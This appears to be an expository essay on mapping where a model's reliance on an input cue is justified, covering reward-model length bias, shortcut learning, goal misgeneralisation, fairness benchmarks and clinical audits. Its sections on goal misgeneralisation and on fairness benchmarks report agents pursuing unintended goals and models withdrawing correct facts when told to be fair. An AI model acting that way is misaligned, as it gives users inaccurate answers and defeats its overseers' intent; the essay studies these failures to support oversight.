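# Mapping where a model's reliance on a cue is justified

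## What a map of justified reliance shows

The same feature of a machine-learning model's input can be a good reason for its output in one situation and a poor one in another. For example, a model that grades answers might favor long ones, which makes sense for a question about how vaccines work, where a longer answer may explain more, but not for "What is the capital of Peru?" A map of justified reliance lists, for each kind of input, how much weight the model gives to a feature and how much weight the feature deserves, so that the person overseeing the model can see where the two differ.

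Reward models make a good first case. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers use these numbers in place of human judgement when they train and evaluate language models. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls reward models black boxes because it is often unclear what a given one rewards.

### A model that is right on average

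A fictional reward model scores answers for a help service. Testers write a shorter and a longer version of each answer and show both versions to human judges and the model. They record how often the judges prefer the longer version and how often the model gives it the higher score. A figure of 50% means no preference for either length.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Judges prefer longer | Model scores longer higher | Gap (points) |
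|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for explanation | 50% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Short factual questions | 30% | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Troubleshooting requests | 20% | 95% | 50% | −45 |
| All requests | 100% | 69% | 69% | 0 |

The bottom row weights each kind of request by its share of traffic. For the judges that gives 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 95 = 69, and for the model 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 69. On average the model responds to length as people do, but in half of the traffic it does not. On short factual questions, extra length raises the model's score although people are indifferent to it. On troubleshooting requests, the model scores a terse reply as highly as the full one that nearly every judge prefers. These two errors contribute +9 and −9 points to the model's average, so they cancel. The average absolute gap, weighted by traffic, is 18 points.

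Medical statisticians have long known this pattern. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) cite a distinction that Gail and Simon drew in 1985 between treatment effects that differ in size across subgroups and those that reverse sign. A gap that reverses sign can disappear from the average, while one that varies only in size would still show up there.

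The exact cancellation is contrived, but the conditions behind it occur in practice. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the value people place on length depends on the question: someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" typically wants a longer answer, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a short one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that some reward models are biased toward verbosity and others against it.

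### Cue, reliance, warrant and gap

A cue is a feature of the input that a model may use. Here the cue is that an answer is the longer of two. The help service wants answers that are correct and complete, and has no interest in length for its own sake. Being correct and complete is the core feature, the property the score should depend on. Length is a proxy for it, a cue that stands in for something more important and harder to observe. A reward model can learn this proxy from its training data because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, longer responses are over-represented among the ones annotators chose.

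Reliance is how much the model's output changes when the cue changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. Reber and colleagues write it, for reward models, as an average treatment effect:

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

R is the reward, X is the prompt, Y(1) is the response with the attribute in question, Y(0) is the same response without it, and E denotes the average. The two responses form a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of an input that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue. Comparing the scores of long and short answers in an existing log would not isolate the effect of length, because the answers may also differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues describe a dataset in which the negative texts also happen to contain more typos. Comparing the scores of its negative and positive texts can then suggest a large effect of sentiment even if the model does not respond to sentiment.

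Length is an awkward cue because lengthening an answer means adding either content or filler, and the pair then measures the effect of whichever was added. The judges and the model must at least be given the same pairs. Otherwise, the comparison is between their responses to different changes.

Warrant is how much the output should change with the cue in a given situation, by a stated standard. In the table the standard is what human judges prefer; another standard, such as whether the answer solves the customer's problem, could give other numbers. The gap is the difference between the two quantities:

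gap(x) = reliance(x) − warrant(x)

Here x stands for the properties of the input. The gap is positive where the model gives the cue too much weight and negative where it gives too little. Measured from indifference (50%), the model's reliance in the three rows is 20, 30 and 0 points, and the warrant is 20, 0 and 45. The table can subtract the percentages directly because the 50s cancel. The subtraction also requires people and the model to share a scale. A human preference can't be subtracted from a raw reward score, which has no natural unit.

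A region is a part of the input space that one can describe by properties of the input, such as "short factual questions". Defining regions this way lets us classify a new question before anyone has judged responses to it. Bu and colleagues instead divided their data into length-sensitive and length-neutral cases by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, which works only for cases that have already been judged. Regions are also partly a convenience of description. Bi and colleagues warn that a partition does not prove that distinct types exist in nature, and that cases near a boundary may be much alike.

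An effect that depends on x has a name in statistics, the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). It is the average effect of a change, for inputs with given properties. Bi and colleagues obtain it from a general formula,

τ(V) = E{Y(1) − Y(0) | V}

in which Y(1) and Y(0) now stand for the outcomes with and without the change, and V is whatever the analyst conditions on. With nothing in V, the formula gives one overall average, as in the bottom row of the table. With membership of a group in V, it gives a group average, as in the other rows. With every measured property of the input in V, it gives the CATE in the full sense. Finer conditioning makes estimation harder. Coarser conditioning brings the original problem back, since the zero for explanation requests could itself be the sum of an excess on simple topics and a shortfall on hard ones.

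### How a model comes to give a cue the wrong weight

Research on shortcut learning partly explains this. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails to recognise them elsewhere. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The training images always showed stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the shape. A test set drawn the same way as the training set could not have revealed this, because rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all pass it.

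*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) states the idea in terms of conditional independence. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks during training, but no longer does so during deployment. A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. In the help service, the usefulness of length changes with the kind of request rather than between training and deployment. Length is informative for one kind and uninformative for another, and both kinds arrive on the same day.

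Researchers disagree on what makes a feature a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions, under which a feature is a shortcut if it fails when the data distribution shifts, if its link to the label is not causal, or if small adversarial changes to the input can break it. All three classify a feature as a whole, which suits the location of a star in a toy image better than it suits length. Length is a shortcut on factual questions but a fair proxy in troubleshooting.

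A cue's usefulness in the training data does not determine how much a model will use it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with two hidden features and varied the two properties independently. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. When the other feature was equally predictive but had a stronger signal, the networks relied on it more. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

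The effect also occurs in real data. Hermann and colleagues found that, on bird photographs, a standard image network responded to the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) similarly distinguishes how informative a feature is from how extractable it is, to explain when a language model's internal representations separate by language. Li and colleagues observed the difference over time, as their network learned the colour in coloured images of digits quickly and the digit only later. Answer length is presumably about as available as a feature can be, while completeness is less available because judging it requires understanding the question.

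The nearest published relative of the gap is the measure that Hermann and colleagues use for this error:

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

They subtract the optimal classifier's reliance rather than treating zero reliance as the target. Their two features correlate, so the best policy makes some use of the less predictive one. Their measure gives one number for a whole model. The formula gap(x) extends it to individual regions, but is not an established measure.

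### Goal misgeneralisation, and what makes it local

In systems that act, this kind of error can look like pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn by trial and error from a reward. By their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent meets conditions unlike those of training and still acts capably, but earns little reward because it appears to optimise something else. This can happen even when the reward is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. For example, a reward model that overvalues length would misspecify the goal of any language model trained on its scores.

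Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so colour and shape both always identified the goal. They then placed it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where the route to the gem ran through the red line). Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training data are consistent with both.

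Later work weakens the case that the result reflects a general preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Screens make yellow from red and green, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents had learned to detect the line through one arbitrary colour channel. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose it over the yellow gem. Changing only the random seed used in training could alter an agent's preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 agents in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and found that shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. Preferences from a first stage of training also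 persisted after a second stage with a different goal. The setups differ, so these results do not contradict one another. They do mean that an overseer cannot tell from the final training task which cue an agent will follow, and has to measure reliance in the particular trained model.

A misgeneralisation is local when the learned behaviour is wrong in one region of the input space and sound elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked examples in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but with no unknowns it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering 8. The region where it fails is easy to describe (expressions with no unknowns), and the failure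 would lower an average score over all expressions only in proportion to how often such expressions occur.

Shah and colleagues describe another case, a simple grid game in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect against monsters, so a nearby shield is a good reason to change course only while monsters are about. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It did shift partly towards apples, but not enough. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

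### Four verdicts

Each region of a map gets one of four verdicts. In the help service, requests for explanation show justified use, since the model responds to length as much as people do. Short factual questions show unjustified use, since the model rewards length where the standard gives it no weight. In milder cases of unjustified use, the standard gives the cue some weight and the model gives it more. Troubleshooting requests show a neglected good reason: length should count there, but the model gives it too little weight, which an audit that looks only for over-used cues will miss.

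The remaining verdict, "not enough evidence", can have two causes. The first is that testers have too few pairs. If the 80% for factual questions came from eight pairs out of ten, an exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%, which includes the judges' 50%. The second is that the data lack overlap, the condition that the cue is both present and absent among comparable inputs. If every troubleshooting answer customers had rated was long, even a large number of ratings could not show how much customers value length there. Bi and colleagues point out that overlap can be adequate in a full sample and fail inside the regions that define a subgroup. A region without evidence should therefore stay blank on the map, because the overseer would read a zero as a sign that the model is sound there.

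To make such a map, the analyst states the standard that makes the cue a good reason, estimates how much reliance is warranted across the input space, measures the model's actual reliance with counterfactual pairs, subtracts one from the other to draw the regions, and checks the result on fresh data before reporting it. Published methods exist for estimating effects that vary across inputs and for measuring how a model responds to a changed cue, but no standard procedure combines them into one map.

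## Choosing the standard that makes a cue a good reason

Whether a model should rely on a cue depends on the standard applied, and researchers who criticise a model for using a cue often don't state theirs. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed 287 papers on "spurious" correlations. In statistics the word describes a correlation that is not causal, but only 4% of the papers used it that way. More often, they called a correlation spurious because it would not hold in new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or was one that a human would not use (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

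One example is a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to detect a metal token technicians place on the patient. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, which helped the model predict how common the disease was at each one. Whether relying on the token is a fault depends on the standard. Its position was informative in those hospitals, but changing it would not affect whether a patient had pneumonia.

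### Predictive, causal and normative warrant

Three standards cover most of what a map needs. The division is a working one, not an established taxonomy.

Under the predictive standard, a cue deserves weight in a region if it adds information about the right answer:

P(Y | C, X) ≠ P(Y | X)

Y is the right answer, C is the cue and X is everything else the model can see. To apply this standard, the analyst needs overlap and cases with known right answers, but not a theory of why the cue works. But the warrant lasts only as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The X-ray token, for example, would lose its warrant as soon as a hospital changed its routine.

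Under the causal standard, a cue deserves weight if changing it would change the right answer. Checking this takes an experiment, or someone who knows the domain well enough to say what the right answer to the altered input would be. The fictional help service met this standard because the judges compared two versions of the same reply, and their choice counted as the right answer.

Under the normative standard, a cue deserves weight if a rule or value permits its use. The analyst needs the rule in writing, the situations it covers and a reason to accept the authority behind it. Data cannot replace any of these. For example, even if an employer found that applicants' religion predicts how long they stay in a job, the law would still generally forbid using it.

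The standards can conflict over a single cue. Uterine fibroids are more common among Black women, so a patient's race carries some information about the diagnosis. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) gave language models a patient's hospital notes and asked whether the notes showed a risk of the condition. They hold that race should not influence the answer, because the task is to find evidence in this patient's history. The predictive standard would give race some weight. The causal standard, applied to what the notes show, gives it none, since writing a different race into the notes does not change the recorded findings. The normative standard, here the rule that defines the task, excludes it.

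Ahsan and Wallace do not want to remove race from all of a model's reasoning, because doing so could also remove clinically relevant information associated with race. But the predictive standard has limits too, because a model can exaggerate a real association between race and a disease. When Ahsan and Wallace asked a version of Google's Gemma 2 to invent patients with uterine fibroids, 99% of the patients were Black.

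### Cues that are necessary but not sufficient

A cue can change the right answer and still be a poor guide by itself. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) illustrate this in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* with two features that researchers had called spurious. The first is a director's name in a film review. A review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant is still positive if another name replaces his. The second is negation in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If one sentence describes a sum that keeps growing, "it will not grow" contradicts it, but nobody can tell what the label should be if "not" is blanked out.

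They describe the difference with two probabilities:

PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y)

PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y)

Xᵢ is the feature, X₋ᵢ is the rest of the input, and Y(…) is the label the input would have after the change in brackets. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if it lost the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example without the feature or the label would gain the label if it gained the feature. A director's name has a low PN and a low PS. Negation has a high PN and a low PS, so a model should use it, but only together with the words around it.

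Both probabilities depend on context. If one sentence describes a happy woman and the other has her angrily remarking that something will not work, the sentences contradict each other even without "not", because "angrily" already conflicts with "happy". A film's title is usually irrelevant, but it matters when a reviewer ranks another film alongside *Titanic*. Joshi and colleagues average over contexts to classify each feature, whereas a map of warrant would keep the contexts separate.

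They then tested two common remedies on a language model, RoBERTa-large, using different features from those in their illustrations. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks, which they added to some sentences so that it correlated with one label. The necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences.

The first remedy was to balance the training data so that the feature no longer indicated the label. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on examples from one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was about the same in both groups for exclamation marks, but models trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially where one sentence followed from the other. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the groups call for different skills, such as recognising synonyms when overlap is high and knowing facts about the world when it is low.

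The second remedy was to delete the feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly projecting out the directions that a linear classifier could use to detect it. Deleting the exclamation marks did little damage. Deleting word overlap led to a large drop in accuracy on the group examined most closely, high-overlap pairs in which neither sentence followed from the other. Treating a necessary cue as irrelevant can therefore make a model worse.

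Estimating these probabilities is laborious because a person has to judge the altered examples. Joshi and colleagues say that domain knowledge is often enough to tell whether a probability is high or low.

### When information and causal effect come apart

In 2021, Gardner and colleagues had proposed that every simple correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examined this idea with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Each review names a food, then has a linking phrase such as "is" or "isn't", then an adjective. The grammar produces the four combinations of food and sentiment with these probabilities:

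| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" is informative, so it has predictive warrant, but it has no causal warrant because replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review. A model that uses the word will fail in a town where α is negative.

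Conversely, changing a word can reverse the sentiment even when the word carries no information about it on its own. Suppose reviewers use negation half the time, whatever their opinion. Positive reviews then read "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing" equally often, and negative ones "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious". "Delicious" and "isn't" each appear as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, but changing either word reverses the sentiment.

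Dividing the reviews into regions removes this second conflict. Among reviews without negation, "delicious" always goes with a positive opinion, and among reviews with negation it always goes with a negative one. The overall correlation was zero because these two strong associations cancelled out. Dividing the reviews doesn't resolve the pizza problem, because in every region "pizza" still predicts the opinion without affecting it. An analyst has to use domain knowledge to decide which standard to apply there, and Eisenstein concludes that no statistical definition of spuriousness can replace that knowledge.

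Both papers studied tasks in which a sentence has a correct label. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the question to human preferences in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 317 million judgements of texts such as jokes, news articles and code. They test whether a predictor of preference reflects something outside the text, such as the time of posting, or only occurs alongside another predictor, as when first-person narration is common in a popular genre. A language model then judges whether the predictor measures the quality of the work.

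They caution that controlling for a feature changes what the analyst measures. A model fitted separately to texts of each length predicts which text people prefer among texts of similar length. That is useful if length is a nuisance, but it removes the effect of length on preference, which a map of length would have to show.

Spangher and colleagues also compared models trained directly on preferences with models restricted to criteria that can be stated in words. They estimate that stated criteria capture at least 85% of the shared, predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. An analyst who uses a written rubric to decide when relying on a cue is justified may miss good reasons that people respond to but cannot put into words.

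### Holism about reasons

Moral philosophers have long debated whether a reason must count the same way in every context. Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can favour an act in one context and not in another. In a stock example, the fact that you borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if you learn that the friend stole it from a library.

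Someone might object that the example leaves out part of the reason. On this objection, the full reason is that you borrowed the book from someone entitled to have it, and that always counts. Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (2002) discusses arguments of this type, which hold that a consideration cannot favour any action unless it favours every action. Dancy replies by denying that whatever fully grounds a fact must guarantee that fact wherever the ground recurs, as Harvard's seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) explains. On his view, the friend's right to the book is a condition that allows the borrowing to count as a reason, but is not part of that reason.

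A map can use either description, because "length is a reason in troubleshooting" and "length in troubleshooting is always a reason" put the same number in the same row. A map also doesn't depend on Dancy's larger conclusion, particularism, which holds that moral judgement can do without principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* contrasts this with generalism, which holds that rational moral thought depends on a suitable supply of principles. A list of regions with a warrant for each is itself a detailed set of principles. The closest philosophical match is the weaker view that Cullity discusses, on which some considerations change direction with context and others do not. In the help service, length changes direction with context, while correctness is a merit in every answer.

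### A benchmark for treating groups differently

Fairness research has tested most directly whether language models apply a normative standard in the right places. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group membership. But ignoring it can be a mistake. US law requires an employer to accommodate an applicant's hijab but not a baseball cap, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

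Their own benchmark has eight tasks of 2,000 questions each. In every task, half the questions warrant treating two groups differently and half warrant treating them the same. Four tasks are descriptive, meaning facts settle the answer, and four are normative, meaning the answer depends on a value stated in the benchmark.

| Task | Type | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has the larger share of a religious group |
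| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is over-represented in a job |
| Law | Descriptive | Whether US law permits different treatment |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has the stronger claim to asylum |
| Stereotypes | Normative | Which assumption about two people would be more harmful |
| Offensive phrases | Normative | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Whether a group needs extra support to enter a job |
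| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid or take part in a cultural practice |

Each question offers two groups and a "no difference" option. Among the 1,000 questions that warrant a difference, A is the number on which the model picks the right group, B the number on which it picks the wrong group and C the number on which it sees no difference. Among the other 1,000, D and E count the answers that single out one group or the other, and F counts the correct answers of "no difference". Wang and colleagues compute two scores:

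DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware (difference awareness) is the share of warranted differences that the model identifies. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) falls when the model differentiates between groups when no difference is warranted. A model that picked the right group whenever a difference was warranted, but never answered "no difference", would score 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores a third on both.

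Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new DiffAware and CtxtAware scores. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware, but DiffAware did not correlate with capability.

They then gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts, such as an instruction to give unbiased answers that do not rely on stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative tasks. Some models even withdrew correct facts. A model that had said women were over-represented in an occupation would answer, when told to be fair, that neither sex was. The asylum task was the exception, perhaps because the prompts led models to grant asylum to one group rather than deny it to both. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware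 but lowered CtxtAware. A general instruction seems to shift a model's reliance on group membership in the same direction everywhere, but the benchmark requires that reliance to increase in some contexts and decrease in others.

The benchmark is narrower than a reader might expect from its 16,000 questions. The legal task, for example, uses 66 scenarios, each phrased in about 15 ways. Half of the tasks concern the United States, and none covers medical reasons for treating groups differently.

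### Do models lack the ability, or default to equal treatment?

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) replies that models can recognise relevant differences, but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same when they have to spot a difference and decide what follows from it in a single step. It proposes separating the steps, so that the model first outputs a judgement on whether group membership matters in the situation and then answers the question in light of that judgement.

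They tested ten models on the four normative tasks and compared the two-stage method with four alternatives. The two-stage method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and task. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 17% to 42% on stereotypes and from 40% to 56% on cultural appropriation. Debiasing prompts still harm this newer model's performance. Asking it to reconsider its answers cut its score on stereotypes from 17% to below 1%.

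Evidence from inside the models supports the idea that they default to equal treatment. In seven open models, Zhang and colleagues identified neurons that became more active when the researchers told the model that equal treatment applied, and others that became more active when they told it that differences mattered. Without either hint, the equal-treatment neurons were more active than the others in over 70% of scenarios in six of the seven models. Switching off the top 100 neurons per layer for either principle lowered performance on the matching questions by 14 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 1.4 points for random neurons.

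The higher DiffAware score overstates how well the method works, though, because it ignores the questions on which equal treatment is right. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware rose from 77% to 90% while its accuracy over all questions fell from 60% to 52%. In the first stage, it classified group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, but the correct figure was 50%. Most of the other models were similarly lopsided. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut has moved to the first stage instead of disappearing.

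Replacing the model's first-stage judgements with correct ones raised its accuracy on affirmative action from 52% to 86%. Its errors there came mainly from wrong judgements about where a difference matters, which is the information a map of warrant supplies. On stereotypes and offensive phrases, correct judgements barely helped most models, and in a few cases the opposite judgement worked as well or better, so this information is not always enough to produce the right answer.

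### Who sets the standard, and what to do when people disagree

Facts can settle a predictive or causal warrant, at least in principle, but a normative warrant needs someone to choose the values. Wang and colleagues let users select the tasks that match their own values and advise against averaging across tasks, since each reflects a different commitment. Zhang and colleagues make a more specific choice by prompting the model to apply two principles from the philosopher John Rawls: equal basic liberties and a rule that inequalities should most benefit the least advantaged. People who reject Rawls could reasonably want a different first stage.

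Developers benefit from a standard that their model meets. Bell and Wang cite a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2022) that parties with differing interests, including developers and intended users, jointly define a model's tests. The same arrangement would suit a map. For a hospital's triage model, the parties might be the developer, emergency doctors, patients and whoever is responsible for compliance with discrimination law. They should agree on the warrant before anyone measures the model's reliance, so that the results cannot influence the standard.

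Even experts who share a standard disagree when they apply it. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025), clinicians reviewed 3,450 labels for how relevant a sentence in a patient's notes was to a question, and agreed with 77% of them. Their most common correction was to downgrade a sentence from essential to supplementary, a disagreement about degree. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) used a third clinician to settle disputes over whether a question was clinically relevant. Its annotators disagreed about the relevance of answers in 32 entries and about their completeness in 116. Completeness is half of the core feature in the help service, so judges there could disagree in similar ways.

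These projects offer parts of a procedure for making a map, though none of them produces one. For each region, the analyst can record the standard, the people who applied it, their separate votes and how they resolved any dispute. A third judge or a majority vote is a fair way to settle disagreements about facts, but works less well for disagreements about values. If half of a panel thinks that a cue deserves 20 points of weight and the other half thinks it deserves none, averaging their answers gives a warranted weight of 10, which nobody supports. Drawing two maps, one for each view, would be more honest and would show the regions where the model is at fault under both.

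### How clinical audits judge demographic cues

Medicine shows why such judgements have to be made case by case. Many audits change a patient's sex or race in a case description and check whether the model's advice changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) traces these tests to the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, but the principle leaves open who is similar. Severe abdominal pain in a woman of childbearing age could be an ectopic pregnancy, so a triage model has good reason to respond to her sex, though it usually has no such reason when a patient has a sprained wrist.

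The rate at which a model changes its advice therefore measures reliance, but it is weak evidence of error without a standard for judging the changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews emergency-triage audits in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. It also describes an audit that used patient outcomes as its standard and found harmful changes in priority linked to psychiatric history, homelessness, age, substance use and frequent visits, but not to race, language or insurance.

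*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) summarises an audit in which Omar and colleagues instead checked whether the differences were medically justified. They tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 variants, and found unjustified differences by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity. Race was among the problems in this audit but not in the other. The choice of standard may explain part of that, although the audits also covered different decisions.

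Some researchers collect the relevance judgements directly. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) had 36 physician trainees label sentences in a set of patient cases as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant to a medical question. At least three trainees saw each case, and a majority vote among those who answered the question correctly decided each sentence's label. The best of the four language models tested matched the trainees' choice of relevant sentences 66% of the time. Models often treated an extreme but irrelevant laboratory value as relevant, and missed subtler clues that the trainees had marked.

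*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same case-by-case approach to exam questions with medical images. The researchers searched the questions for details such as race, sex, occupation, travel and housing, and kept 302 in which they could delete or neutralise the detail without altering the medical content. Experts checked 50 of these edits and found all valid. The researchers recommend keeping age or sex where it is clinically necessary and documenting why. They treat medical devices the same way, since a chest tube in an X-ray may be the finding being tested in one question and a clue that gives away the answer in another.

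## Finding where the cue carries information

Once the parties have agreed on a standard, the next step is to find where the cue meets it. Under the predictive standard, this means finding the regions where the cue adds information about the right answer beyond what the rest of the input provides. Computer scientists who study context-specific independence have tools for determining whether a cue adds any information in a given region. Medical statisticians face a graded version of this question when they decide for which patients a convenient laboratory test can replace the outcome that matters.

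### Independence that holds only in some contexts

Two variables are conditionally independent, given a third, if someone who knows the third learns nothing more about one of them from the other. The usual definition requires this for every value of the third variable. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, defined a weaker relation that may hold for only one value. Y is independent of Z, given K and the context C = c, if

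P(Y | Z, K, C = c) = P(Y | K, C = c)

for every combination of Z and K that can occur in that context. In the fictional help service, Y could be whether an answer is good, Z whether it is long, K whether it covers the question and C the kind of request. (C stood for the cue in the formula for the predictive standard. Here the cue is Z.) If the equation holds for short factual questions, then length adds nothing there to what coverage already reveals, although it may add a good deal elsewhere.

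Such relations are common in everyday systems. Poole and Zhang (2003), in *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of a house with central air conditioning. The indoor temperature depends on the thermostat and not the weather while the system is on, and on the weather and not the thermostat while it is off.

Boutilier and colleagues worked with Bayesian networks, which are graphs with arrows between variables. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. These tables grow quickly as parents are added. *Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting* (Kumar and Kuželka, 2021) cites a textbook case in which fever depends on ten diseases, so a doctor would have to supply 1,024 probabilities. If one of the diseases always causes a high fever, half of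 those entries are the same.

A tree can store that number once. A lookup in this tree-shaped table starts at the root, checks the variable named there, follows the branch for its value, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability. If a variable appears on none of the paths that fit a context, it cannot affect the probability in that context. Boutilier and colleagues call the arrow from such a variable vacuous.

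Deleting the vacuous arrows leaves a smaller graph for that context. The analyst can then apply d-separation, the standard test for independence in graphs, which checks whether every path between two variables is blocked. In a chain (A → B → D) or a path through a common cause (A ← B → D), observing B blocks the path. A path through a common effect (A → B ← D) is blocked by default, and observing B opens it.

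When running this test, the analyst has to count the context itself among the observed variables. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) proves that the distribution in a context obeys the pruned graph under that condition. In practice, a region should therefore not depend on anything the cue influences. Suppose an analyst defines a region as "answers that customers rated highly", and customers reward both length and coverage. Within this region, a short answer probably covered the question, because its length did not earn the rating. Length and coverage are then correlated in the region even if they are unrelated among answers in general. Defining the region by the kind of request avoids this problem, since the customer sends the request before anyone writes an answer.

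### A worked table

The following invented table gives the probability that an answer is good.

| Kind of request | Covers the question, long | Covers the question, short | Does not cover it, long | Does not cover it, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Requests for explanation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Written as a tree, the table splits first on the kind of request. The branch for short factual questions then splits only on coverage and ends in two leaves. The branch for explanations splits on both coverage and length and ends in four. No path for short factual questions includes length, so the arrow from length to quality is vacuous there.

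Every independence found this way is real, but Boutilier and colleagues point out that the method can miss some. In this tree, among long answers that cover the question, the probability is 0.9 for both kinds of request, so the kind of request makes no difference. The tree doesn't show this because it checks the kind of request first, so that variable is on every path. *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2013) avoids the dependence on the order of checks by labeling each arrow with the contexts in which the arrow disappears.

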